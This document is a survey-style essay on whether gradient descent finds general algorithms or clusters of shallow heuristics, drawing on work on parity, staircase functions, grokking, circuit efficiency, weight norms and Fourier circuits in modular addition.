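The experimenters found two sloping canyons in the loss that meet in a shared basin. They had expected a flat valley, because if the two circuits were fully redundant, the network could lose either one without raising its loss. A network partway up one canyon relies mostly on one circuit. Any sideways move raises its loss, and moving downhill leads to the point where both circuits work. Close to that point, the canyons merge into the smooth basin and the two directions no longer stand out.

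On the greedy account, a network that has learned to read digits goes on to learn the patterns. The valley's slope drives this further learning, which would not happen in a flat valley because gradient descent stops where the loss is flat.

The other experiment in the post fits this view less well. It used modular addition, where a network builds several circuits that each supply part of the answer. A purely greedy search should find these circuits one at a time, at random intervals, so two would rarely form together. But pairs or triples often formed at the same time or nearly so. The post acknowledges that this complicates its account and suggests that the finer shape of the loss may be responsible, but it offers no statistical analysis of the timing. Some circuits may make others easier to learn, in which case the pieces are less independent than this view assumes.

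### Parity

Parity is the clearest case of an algorithm that training cannot assemble piece by piece. The task is to determine whether a hidden selection of random input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose the selection is bits 2, 5 and 9. A network that uses only bits 2 and 5 is right exactly half the time, because bit 9 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 reverses the answer. A network that includes a wrong bit is also right half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner guessing a selection cannot tell from its accuracy which bits are right until the whole selection is right.

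Yet the solution is compact. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that one hidden layer with k + 1 neurons can compute the parity of k bits exactly. The data also identify the k bits, given about as many examples as there are input bits. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits were selected, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how solving these equations recovers the selection.

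Neural networks have long had difficulty with parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that parity was a central topic of Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and that the book contributed to the scepticism about such networks in the 1970s.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explain the problem in terms of the gradient. With d input bits there are 2<sup>d</sup> possible selections. They asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights would change if a different selection were the right one. Its variance across all selections is at most

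G<sup>2</sup> / 2<sup>d</sup>,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At 30 bits the denominator is about a billion, so the gradient points in almost the same direction whatever the answer is. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) draws the general conclusion that when the gradient barely depends on the target, the outcome of training probably doesn't depend on it either. The bound applies to every architecture. In an experiment with a hidden layer ten times as wide as the input, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits.

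That argument covers a parity chosen at random, and older proofs cover only the worst case for each algorithm. Neither explains why one fixed parity, such as that of all the input bits, is also hard for networks to learn. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the number of steps needed to learn a fixed parity grows exponentially with the number of selected bits. Their proof covers gradient descent with added noise on networks with one hidden layer and ordinary random starting weights. However, its constants are loose. With 1,000 neurons, 3,000 input bits, noise of size 1 and a million steps, the guarantee applies only to parities of about 2,200 or more selected bits, far beyond the point where training fails in practice.

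Parity is limited as evidence because its hardness applies to ordinary networks. Shoshani and Shamir note that SGD can learn any parity if someone specially designs the architecture and starting weights so that the network in effect solves the linear equations. Vaintrob similarly suggests that a network with some ability in language and logic could solve parity by a less direct route.

Ordinary networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network designs on inputs of up to 30 bits, with two to four bits selected. For every design and case, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Two results suggest that this fall was not a lucky guess at the end of a blind search. In a million runs of one set-up, none succeeded unusually early, whereas some blind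 searches would have. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, and hardly on which examples the network saw.

A partly correct guess doesn't improve accuracy, but the gradient still contains a faint signal. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) estimates its strength. If four bits out of 100 are selected, the signal at the start is about one part in 1,000 for each selected bit and one part in 100,000 for each of the others, ignoring constant factors. That difference adds up over many steps, so the earlier blind-search estimate is too pessimistic about small indivisible pieces. This gradient signal weakens quickly as the piece gets larger.

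Parity shows that a compact algorithm can be too hard for a network to learn. But it doesn't support the view that networks learn shallow heuristics instead, because a heuristic that reads only some of the selected bits is useless for predicting parity.

### Staircases and leaps

To separate the effect of size from that of partial progress, Abbe and colleagues compare two targets that depend on the same four hidden bits. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, parity is simply a product, so the first target is z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>z<sub>3</sub>z<sub>4</sub>. The other is a "staircase":

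z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>z<sub>3</sub> + z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>z<sub>3</sub>z<sub>4</sub>

The staircase is no simpler than the product, since it contains the product as its last term. But a network learns the staircase in about d steps, while the product alone takes about d<sup>3</sup>. With 100 input bits, that is roughly 100 steps compared with a million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

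The staircase is faster to learn because its first term depends on a single bit, which the network can easily find by gradient descent. Once the network responds to z<sub>1</sub>, finding z<sub>2</sub> through the term z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> is about as easy as finding a single bit. Each further term adds one more bit. To learn the product alone, the network has to find all four bits together.

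Abbe and colleagues define a target's leap, L, to capture this. It is the largest number of new bits that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training takes about d<sup>L−1</sup> steps, and never fewer than about d. The table applies this formula to targets that depend on six hidden bits out of 100.

| Target | Leap | Approximate training steps |
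| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of all six bits | 6 | 10 billion |
| Product of three bits, plus product of all six | 3 | 10,000 |
| Full staircase of six terms | 1 | 100 |

Adding one term makes the target a million times faster to learn, even though the target takes longer to describe. Methods that cannot build new features during training do not benefit from the extra term. Kernel methods, which only adjust the weights on a fixed set of features, need on the order of d<sup>6</sup> examples, or a trillion, for each of the three targets.

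Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a target whose terms involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each new term. Their proof is narrower than the conjecture, because it applies only to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, on inputs drawn from a bell curve and for a restricted family of targets. It also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays small. If a network can find hundreds of relevant bits one by one, but the target also contains the parity of many of them, the network may find all the bits easily and still struggle to combine them.

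These results support the claim that training time depends more on useful intermediate steps than on size. They also weaken the conclusion that shallow pieces win, because the network trained on the staircase learns the four-bit product, which it could not have learned in the same time without the intermediate steps.

### Algorithms written into the weights

Another way to study findability is to build a known algorithm into a network by hand and compare it with what training finds. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, did this for graph neural networks, which repeatedly update a list of numbers at every node of a graph (a set of points joined by links). They wrote breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford directly into the weights. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one ring of neighbours at a time. Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly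 updating the distances to all nodes. The smallest version of Bellman-Ford fitted into about 500 parameters.

They also trained networks on these tasks and on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can and then backs up to the last untried branch. Breadth-first search can handle many nodes at once, while computer scientists suspect that depth-first search has to proceed step by step. The training graphs had between 4 and 16 nodes. On graphs of those sizes, the networks scored about 99 per cent on all three tasks. On larger graphs, depth-first search collapsed:

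| Task | Average score on larger graphs | Same, trained without records of intermediate steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Depth-first search normally comes with longer and more complicated records of its steps. To test whether this explained its lower score, Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the records for breadth-first search by expanding one neighbour at a time. Breadth-first search still scored 92.9 per cent, while depth-first search scored only 11.7 per cent even with simpler records. They conclude that gradient descent learns shallow parallel algorithms best, though they call this hypothesis preliminary.

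A network could score well without having learned the textbook algorithm. In the networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, the attention pattern (which nodes draw on which neighbours) resembled the hand-built version only in the first few steps. When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained a hand-built network further, it sometimes moved away from the correct solution, depending on the order of the data.

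This is good evidence that training can miss a compact solution that the architecture can hold. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, partly because graph networks update every node at once, which suits them to parallel algorithms. The hand-built solutions also keep each quantity in a single number, whereas trained networks spread information widely. Saldyt and Kambhampati expected such artificial settings to be unstable, and a more natural encoding of the same algorithm might survive further training. They also did not identify the pieces inside the failed depth-first networks. A cluster of heuristics would produce a drop from 99 to 12 per cent, but a single procedure that breaks down on large graphs could too.

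### Shallow pieces that add up to a deep algorithm

The main reply to this argument, which the low-hanging fruit post itself raises, is that after a network has learned several parallel circuits, a new circuit can take their outputs as its inputs. Each new circuit may be shallow and easy to learn, but repeating the process can produce a highly sequential algorithm. Vaintrob adds that gradient descent can edit a modular but poor solution into a better, less parallel one. Several theorems from 2026 show that such construction is possible.

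*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies targets that extend the staircase idea. With 16 input bits, the target is a weighted sum of eight products of two bits, four products of four, two products of eight and the product of all 16. The last term is the full parity, which ordinary training fails to learn when it is the whole target. In this sum, the first layer learns the pairs, and each later layer multiplies results from the layer below. The depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so 1,024 bits take 11 layers.

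The same paper proves that for long enough inputs, no network of fixed depth comes close to these targets if its width is moderate, its weights are bounded and its neurons respond smoothly. Stepwise training therefore finds a deep algorithm where no moderate-sized cluster of shallow pieces would work, so the theorem does not show which of the two training would find if both were available. The training method is also unusual, because it adjusts one weight at a time, finishes each layer before starting the next and deletes small weights. Whether ordinary training of all layers together would succeed is an open question.

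Targets with explicit intermediate terms are convenient for proofs, but most training data give only an input and a final label. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, show that inputs and labels can be enough. Their data come from an artificial grammar in which a label expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into several more, and after L rounds the result is the input. A deep convolutional network, trained layer by layer, learns to recover the label without seeing the intermediate symbols.

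If each symbol has four possible expansions into two symbols, and the expansion is repeated for five rounds, the deep network needs on the order of 4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1,000, examples. The researchers who devised these grammars conjectured that a shallow network would need about 4<sup>32</sup>, or 18 billion billion. The stepwise method works here because the final label is correlated with the lower-level symbols, so the lower layers can learn something useful before the upper ones have learned anything. Parity lacks this correlation. The lower layers must also avoid fitting parts of the target that the upper layers should learn, and the next layer must be able to use what they learn.

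Labels for the intermediate steps make deeper algorithms learnable. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that layer-by-layer training can learn a hierarchy of labels of any depth up to a polynomial in the size of the problem, if each label is a simple function of simpler ones. He can construct labels that make any circuit of moderate size learnable, even one that training could probably never learn from its final outputs alone. Daniely suggests that the internet supplies such labels in practice, because people have described many things at many levels of detail. But his theorem requires every example to have all its labels, and he acknowledges that real examples usually have only one.

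Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested how much labels for the intermediate steps help. Each input was a set of k images of sloping lines, and the task was to say whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. One network trained for 20,000 steps on the final answer alone. Another trained for 2,500 steps and was also given the direction of each line. The second network learned much faster, and the gap widened as k grew, until the first made no visible progress.

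Language models can get intermediate labels from worked solutions, but these labels make a sequential algorithm learnable only in some settings. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses training in stages, where each new layer builds on the results of the layers below and needs only one gradient step on a fresh batch of data. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn graph search, including depth-first search, from examples that write out every step. Saldyt and Kambhampati also supplied records of the intermediate steps, but their networks still failed at depth-first search on larger graphs.

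The layers of a deep solution can sometimes be learned together rather than one at a time. Barak and colleagues built a task that a network can learn when its layers are trained together but not when they are trained separately. So a layer that is useless by itself can still be learned if the layers above it change at the same time.

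## The view that general circuits overtake shallow ones as training continues

Training usually continues after a network first fits its data, so the shallow pieces that come first need not last. On this view, further training strengthens circuits that work for many examples and weakens those that work for few, until one general circuit does most of the work. The main evidence is grokking, a late jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. (Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the experimenters kept out of training.)

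In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small networks that learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like addition on a 113-hour clock). *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that test accuracy can stay near zero for many passes through the training data before it rises abruptly. Two proposed causes of this rise are the number of examples that reinforce a circuit and the size of the weights the circuit needs.

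### Circuits that many examples reinforce

Each training example pushes the network towards circuits that answer it correctly. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argues that a circuit which answers many examples is reinforced more often and so eventually takes over from circuits that answer few. Suppose a transformer has to store the answers to two unrelated questions. It could use two attention heads (components that pick out particular tokens), one for each answer, or a single head that detects either question. Training on either question reinforces the single head, whereas each separate head is reinforced only by its own question. Small weight changes from training on everything else gradually damage the separate heads, which have fewer chances to recover.

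Pope uses "general" to mean only that a circuit is right on many training examples. The single head in this case is still memorising and would fail on new questions.

Suppose one general circuit covers all 1,000 training examples and each of ten heuristics covers 100. The gradient is an average over examples, so all 1,000 strengthen the general circuit while only 100 strengthen each heuristic. Other things being equal, the general circuit's contribution to any given answer grows ten times as fast as a heuristic's.

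Pope expects circuits to merge in stages. For example, in multiplication that wraps around at 97, ordinary multiplication gives the right answer when the product is below 97. Subtracting 97 works for products from 97 to 193, subtracting 194 works for the next range, and 96 such rules cover every case. Halfway through training, a network might contain many of these rules. It would become general once it could work out which multiple of 97 to subtract. The network would thus move gradually from a cluster of heuristics to an algorithm, but Pope had not confirmed this by experiment.

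Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified network. Gates switch parts of the network on or off for each input, and the rest is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. The network has to learn to connect each of 10 kinds of input to each of 10 kinds of output. It can reach zero training error either by building a separate pathway for each of the 100 routes or by sending them all through one shared hidden layer.

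The gradient on a weight is a sum over all the routes that use it. If P routes share a hidden layer, that layer learns at a rate proportional to P, and the layers on either side learn at a rate proportional to √P. With 100 shared routes, the hidden layer learns 100 times as fast as it would in a separate pathway, and the outer layers learn 10 times as fast. When both kinds of pathway are present, the shared one reduces the error first, leaving little error to train the separate ones.

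The shared pathway also handled routes the network had never trained on, but only under certain conditions. It dominated reliably once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, using thousands of tasks created by rotating the inputs and rearranging the outputs. The starting weights also had to be small. When they were large, the networks learned the trained routes just as well but failed on the others.

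This is good evidence that gradient descent tends to find shared solutions rather than separate ones when both are equally easy to build. It is weaker evidence about how a long algorithm competes with short heuristics, because the experimenters set the gates themselves and every pathway had the same depth. When there is little to share, the same mathematics can lead to separate solutions. On a task with four possible inputs, an ordinary network learned at almost the same pace as a gated one that used a different pathway for each input.

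Two later papers extend the idea to transformers. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that gradients shared between examples lead language models to solutions that generalise, and report that this helps explain how circuits emerge. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) compares 12-layer networks that differ in how often they reuse the same weights on one input. A network with no reuse never generalised to cases unlike its training data. One use of a shared block was not enough either, but two or more could be. Reuse gives the shared weights more gradient, as Pope's argument requires, but it also makes the same stored information available at several steps, which might be the real reason these networks generalise.

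One difficulty with using shared gradients to explain grokking is the timing. If shared gradients push the general circuit hardest, it should form first, as it does in Saxe and colleagues' race. Pope answers that shallow circuits are easier to form. A half-built general circuit may give no useful output for the examples to reinforce, so its advantage begins only once it partly works.

The other difficulty is that extra size protects shallow circuits. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) analyses two unrelated tasks, one of which supplies 90 per cent of the training examples. A network with a single neuron learns the frequent task and forgets what it learns about the rare one during the long gaps between its examples. With two neurons, each neuron specialises in one task and the network retains both. An oversized network can give each circuit its own neurons, so Pope's argument about forgetting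 depends on circuits sharing weights, or on something else that weakens unused ones.

### Circuits that do the same work with smaller weights

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had offered a different explanation before Pope's post. A network's loss still falls when it becomes more confident in answers that are already right. Shah suggested that memorising is complicated, so a memorising network might give each right answer a probability of only 0.95, whereas the simpler general solution can easily reach 0.99. The loss on an example is about 0.05 for the memorising network and 0.01 for the general one. In Shah's account, gradient descent first finds a memorising solution, then moves more or less at random until it reaches the general one, after which the network quickly becomes more confident in the right answers.

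Pope objected that memorising is easy for a network, which only has to recognise a question and produce the stored answer. He also pointed out that general circuits overtake shallow ones slowly. In one of Power and colleagues' runs, test accuracy rose from about step 30,000 to step 800,000, roughly three quarters of the run. The rise looks sudden only because the graph has a logarithmic scale. Shah replied that progress is slow because a network that already answers nearly everything correctly has tiny gradients. In another run, the loss on test examples began to fall about 10,000 steps before the training loss did, and Shah acknowledged that his account did not predict this.

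If the general solution is already in place and only small gradients hold it back, a much higher learning rate (the size of each training step) should speed up the takeover. The exchange led Tom Lieberum, another researcher, to test this on modular addition, where a tenfold increase shortened the takeover from about 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's own experiment, a tenfold increase stopped the network from ever generalising fully, while a fiftyfold increase helped. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Lieberum found no increase that worked. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked very well from the start of training but destroyed progress if he made it during grokking. Shah concluded that one can't simply raise the learning rate once grokking begins, so the experiments did not settle the dispute.

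Shah later helped turn his account into a more precise theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). The theory starts from weight decay, the penalty on large weights. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Larger weights generally produce larger logits and more confidence, which lowers the loss, but they also increase the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights.

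If a network contains a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and both answer all the training examples correctly, it can lower its total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues argue that this produces grokking if the general circuit is also slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and gradient descent adjusted only their strengths. The table that was right on the test examples took over late when it was both efficient and slow to learn. It never took over when it was inefficient, and there was no delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

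### The critical size of the dataset

According to Varma and colleagues, how efficient a general circuit is compared with a memorising one depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs more weight to store each added example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A general circuit that already answers the new example correctly does not have to change, so its efficiency stays the same.

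Weight decay is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the costs of separate parts add up. For illustration, suppose that the general circuit needs a total of G to reach a certain confidence, and that each memorised example needs c to reach the same confidence. With D examples, memorising costs cD. The two costs are equal at

D<sub>crit</sub> = G / c

If G is 2,000 and c is 1, the critical size is 2,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the penalty for memorising is half the penalty for the general circuit, and with 8,000 it is four times the general circuit's. Doubling weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same. Varma and colleagues assume only that memorising more examples increases the penalty, not that each example adds the same amount.

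This argument has the same form as the earlier comparison in bits. It also has the same limit, because extra examples increase a cluster's total squared weights only if they require new heuristics. For sums of numbers below 100, weight decay would still favour the carry procedure if its squared weights totalled less than those of the 500 rules, but adding more such sums would not increase the pressure to switch.

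### Tests and a reversal

Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible inputs. To measure how large the weights must be for memorising, they trained small transformers on random labels, which have no rule to learn. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, while networks that had learned the general procedure did not. However, the results varied a lot between random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed smaller weights than the general one.

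Grokking can be reversed by removing data. Varma and colleagues first trained a network on all the questions, so that it learned the general circuit, and then continued training on a small subset. Although the general circuit already answered every question in the subset correctly, accuracy on the other questions fell almost to zero when the subset was below a certain size. They call this ungrokking. This threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts, and they found similar drops on other tasks.

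Ungrokking is difficult to explain by shared gradients alone. If 1,000 examples remain, all of them still reinforce the general circuit, while only one reinforces each stored answer, so shared gradients would predict that the general circuit survives. The efficiency theory predicts that it will not, because storing a small number of answers takes less weight than the general circuit does.

Near the critical training-set size, the theory allows either one circuit to dominate or a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with only partial test accuracy after a late rise, as expected from a mixture. Others stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that each new rise came from a more efficient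 general circuit that had taken longer to learn.

The theory's main gap is that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, though it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself similarly favours efficient circuits. They also caution that sharp takeovers depend on having two kinds of solution with nothing in between. Shah had similarly told Pope that he thought most networks probably do combine shallow circuits into more general ones, which would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly, and that grokking occurs when no such intermediate steps exist. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter also described grokking as a special case in which roughly one solution generalises well. If so, the clearest examples of a takeover come from tasks that lack the partly general heuristics found in language models.

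### Whether one circuit can turn into another

Even if a general circuit would be better, training may not reach it. One reader of Pope's post compared the problem to metals. A piece of metal consists of many small crystals, and often a single large crystal would have less energy. But the small crystals may never merge, because atoms have to pass through a higher-energy state on the way, and the rate of merging falls exponentially with the height of that barrier. Similarly, a shallow circuit that contributes to correct answers could persist because removing it would make the network less accurate.

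The reader's other example came from chip design. Engineers can build a multiplier from a cascade of adders, or use Karatsuba's method, which splits the numbers into parts to save multiplications. Any series of small changes that turns one design into the other seems to pass through designs that multiply badly.

One reply was that a large network has so many weights that some change to them will almost always weaken the shallow circuit and strengthen the general one without raising the loss. A reader doubted this because training makes weights depend on one another. A memory chip, for instance, has millions of connections, and changing any one makes it worse, although changing many together might improve it.

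Another reply was that a large network could contain both multipliers and output a weighted average of their results. Since both give the right answer, the network can shift gradually from one to the other without losing accuracy. The reader pointed out that this explains how a network drops one of two methods it already has, but not how it acquires the second. The person who suggested the average agreed that a network was unlikely to develop two multiplication methods at once by chance.

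Grokking on modular addition still seems to follow this route. Varma and colleagues cite earlier work in which the general circuit, a trigonometric procedure, grew smoothly alongside the stored answers long after training accuracy was perfect. Extra width makes this easier because the new circuit doesn't need to reuse the old one's neurons. The barrier argument is therefore stronger against converting one circuit into another than against building a second one and then removing the first. However, each stage of building the second circuit must still improve the network a little, and good shallow circuits leave less to improve.

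Pope proposed a direct test for merging. As general circuits form, a few neurons should become important for many different answers, so deleting the most important neurons should do more and more damage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* suggests that this test could mislead. In its experiments, the number of neurons a grokked network relied on depended strongly on the training method and hardly at all on the random start. Of eight standard methods, only one, which rescales each neuron's weights separately, spread the circuit widely. Spreading out the output weights of a finished circuit also left its test accuracy unchanged. A general circuit can therefore be spread over many neurons, and a small set of important neurons may mainly reflect the training method.

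### Whether the weights have to shrink

If weight decay drives the takeover, one might expect a network's weights to shrink as it generalises. Researchers usually measure the weights' overall size by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations and tracked the norm in 20 of them. In all 14 that showed a clear delay between memorising and generalising, the norm had fallen by the time the network generalised, typically to 42 per cent of its value at the end of memorisation. Networks whose norm fell faster tended to generalise earlier.

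We can't tell from those runs whether the fall was necessary, because every configuration included weight decay, which shrinks weights anyway. Kataria also found that doubling the training data made networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling the width made only a 1.2-fold difference. That fits the idea that extra data makes memorising more demanding.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that the weight norm at which normally trained networks grokked hardly varied for a given task and weight decay. They then held the norm at a chosen level by rescaling the weights after every step. The table gives the median results for addition modulo 59.

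| Norm held at | Steps until the network generalised |
| --- | --- |
| 85% of the usual value | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

The networks eventually generalised at every norm level, so no particular norm was necessary. But each extra 10 per cent in the norm roughly doubled the delay, until the norm reached about 125 per cent of its usual value. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. At the highest norm, no network generalised within 20,000 steps, so anyone who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that a large norm prevents grokking.

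Large weights plausibly cause the delay by making the memorising circuit's answers very confident, though Truong and colleagues do not derive this. The gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as the right answer's lead over the others grows, so little gradient would be left to build the general circuit. This would fit Shah's point about tiny gradients. The effect was much weaker in transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, because the size of most weights then has little influence on the output.

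Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (*When Data Falls Short*, 2025) obtained general solutions without weight decay and while the weight norm was rising. They first trained a transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised. They then trained a new network on arithmetic modulo 107, partly by having it imitate the older one's output probabilities. The new network generalised quickly from only 20 per cent of the possible questions, whereas a network trained the same way without the older one had still not generalised after 30,000 steps.

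Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is essential. This seems right, but their method gives the new network information from a general solution, so it doesn't show how ordinary training finds one. The result also doesn't contradict Varma and colleagues' account of critical size. Twenty per cent of the questions is about 2,290 examples, which is more than any of the datasets Varma and colleagues used in their experiment near the critical size. Singh and colleagues use the term for the amount of data below which networks do not generalise in practice. This can be larger than the critical size in Varma and colleagues' sense, because grokking becomes extremely slow as the data shrink.

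The findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish efficiency from the weight norm. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces more output from weights of the same size. If an experimenter holds the norm fixed, moving weight to the more efficient circuit still increases confidence and lowers the loss. Without weight decay, larger logits keep lowering the loss, so the norm can rise even as the network comes to rely on the general circuit. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that the norm must fall for the general circuit to take over, but not against efficiency as a reason it takes over when weight decay is present.

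### Small weights and exact rules

A norm is also a poor measure of how complicated a network is. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues used compression to measure complexity instead. Complexity rose as networks memorised, then fell when those with regularisation (a training penalty such as weight decay) came to generalise. A network without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. Regularisation and simplicity don't always go together, however.

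In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether training preserves an exact rule that a network already has. They started with small networks that perfectly or almost perfectly followed simple grammars, such as one that produces a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained them further with gradient descent, using no penalty, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), or a penalty on their squares (L2, which works much like weight decay). The table shows how far the test loss was above the theoretical minimum.

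| Grammar | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matching brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every version moved the networks away from the exact rule, and the penalties moved them further. On the bracket task, both penalties also raised the training loss, which suggests that the exact rule needed larger weights than the penalties allowed. So when the efficient circuit takes over, the network learns the general rule only if that rule can work with small weights.

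Abudy and colleagues compared these penalties with one based on description length, which counts the bits needed to write the network down. Under their scheme, a weight of 0.02234, written as 1,117/50,000, takes more bits than the larger weight 0.1, written as 1/10. Gradient descent can't minimise a count of bits, so they searched by making random changes to a population of networks and keeping the best ones. When the search changed only the weights, on a grammar for a fragment of English, the loss ended 0.8 per cent above the minimum with the description-length penalty and 39.3 per cent above it with L2.

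However, the larger differences came from this search, and the changes under gradient descent were small. Abudy and colleagues also measured how closely each network matched the grammar's exact probabilities, so a somewhat higher loss does not mean that the network had replaced its rule with heuristics.

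## The view that networks add many small computations together

A network can answer reliably by adding up the outputs of many small computations, even if each one is often wrong. The views covered so far treat a general algorithm and a cluster of heuristics as rivals, but this kind of network could be described as either, depending partly on whether the small computations are counted separately or as one.

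Kaarel Hänni outlined this picture in the exchange among Lucius and colleagues, using group multiplication as the example. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into a third, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network has to learn which rearrangement results from doing one and then another. In Hänni's picture, each circuit converts both inputs into something simpler, combines them in that form and converts the result back. A circuit could record only whether each rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Two odd rearrangements always combine into an even one, so the circuit can then rule out the 60 odd answers, but it can't help choose among the 60 even ones. Other circuits provide other partial information about the answer, and the network adds their results together.

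Hänni compared this to Solomonoff induction, which also adds up many programs' predictions instead of relying on the shortest program. The analogy is loose, because those programs have made no mistakes so far, while each of Hänni's circuits makes many. He presented the picture, which was based on conversations with Dmitry Vaintrob, as plausible rather than established.

### How errors cancel

Suppose three circuits answer 100 yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each circuit is wrong on 30 of them. The number of questions the majority gets wrong depends on how the circuits' errors overlap.

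| Where the circuits err | Questions the majority gets wrong | Variance, across questions, of the share of circuits that err |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on the same 30 questions | 30 | 0.21 |
| Independently of one another | About 22 | 0.07 |
| Each on a different 30 questions | 0 | 0.01 |

When circuits make independent errors, combining three helps only a little, but combining many helps a lot. If each circuit is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98 per cent. Adding circuits doesn't improve accuracy if they all err on the same questions.

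Hänni thought trained circuits might do better than independent ones, because training selects circuits that cover each other's weaknesses. The share of circuits that err would then vary less from input to input than if errors were independent, as in the last row of the table.

### Addition on a clock face

Researchers understand this kind of summing best in modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after grokking.

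The network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. At frequency 1, the hand moves 1/113 of a turn for each unit, and at frequency 14 it moves 14/113 of a turn. The network combines the angles of the two inputs, a and b, into the angle of their sum. It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the frequency. The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

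In principle, one frequency is therefore enough, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 puts the hand 112/113 of a turn away, almost back where it started, and scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies and added up their scores. The table shows the effect if all five have equal weight. The highest-scoring wrong answer is then off by 16.

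| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The right answer leads by 2.41, compared with 0.0015 at frequency 14 alone. A network with only that frequency would need much larger weights to multiply its scores by about 1,600 and get the same lead.

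Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on these five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it. The network also used largely separate neurons for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

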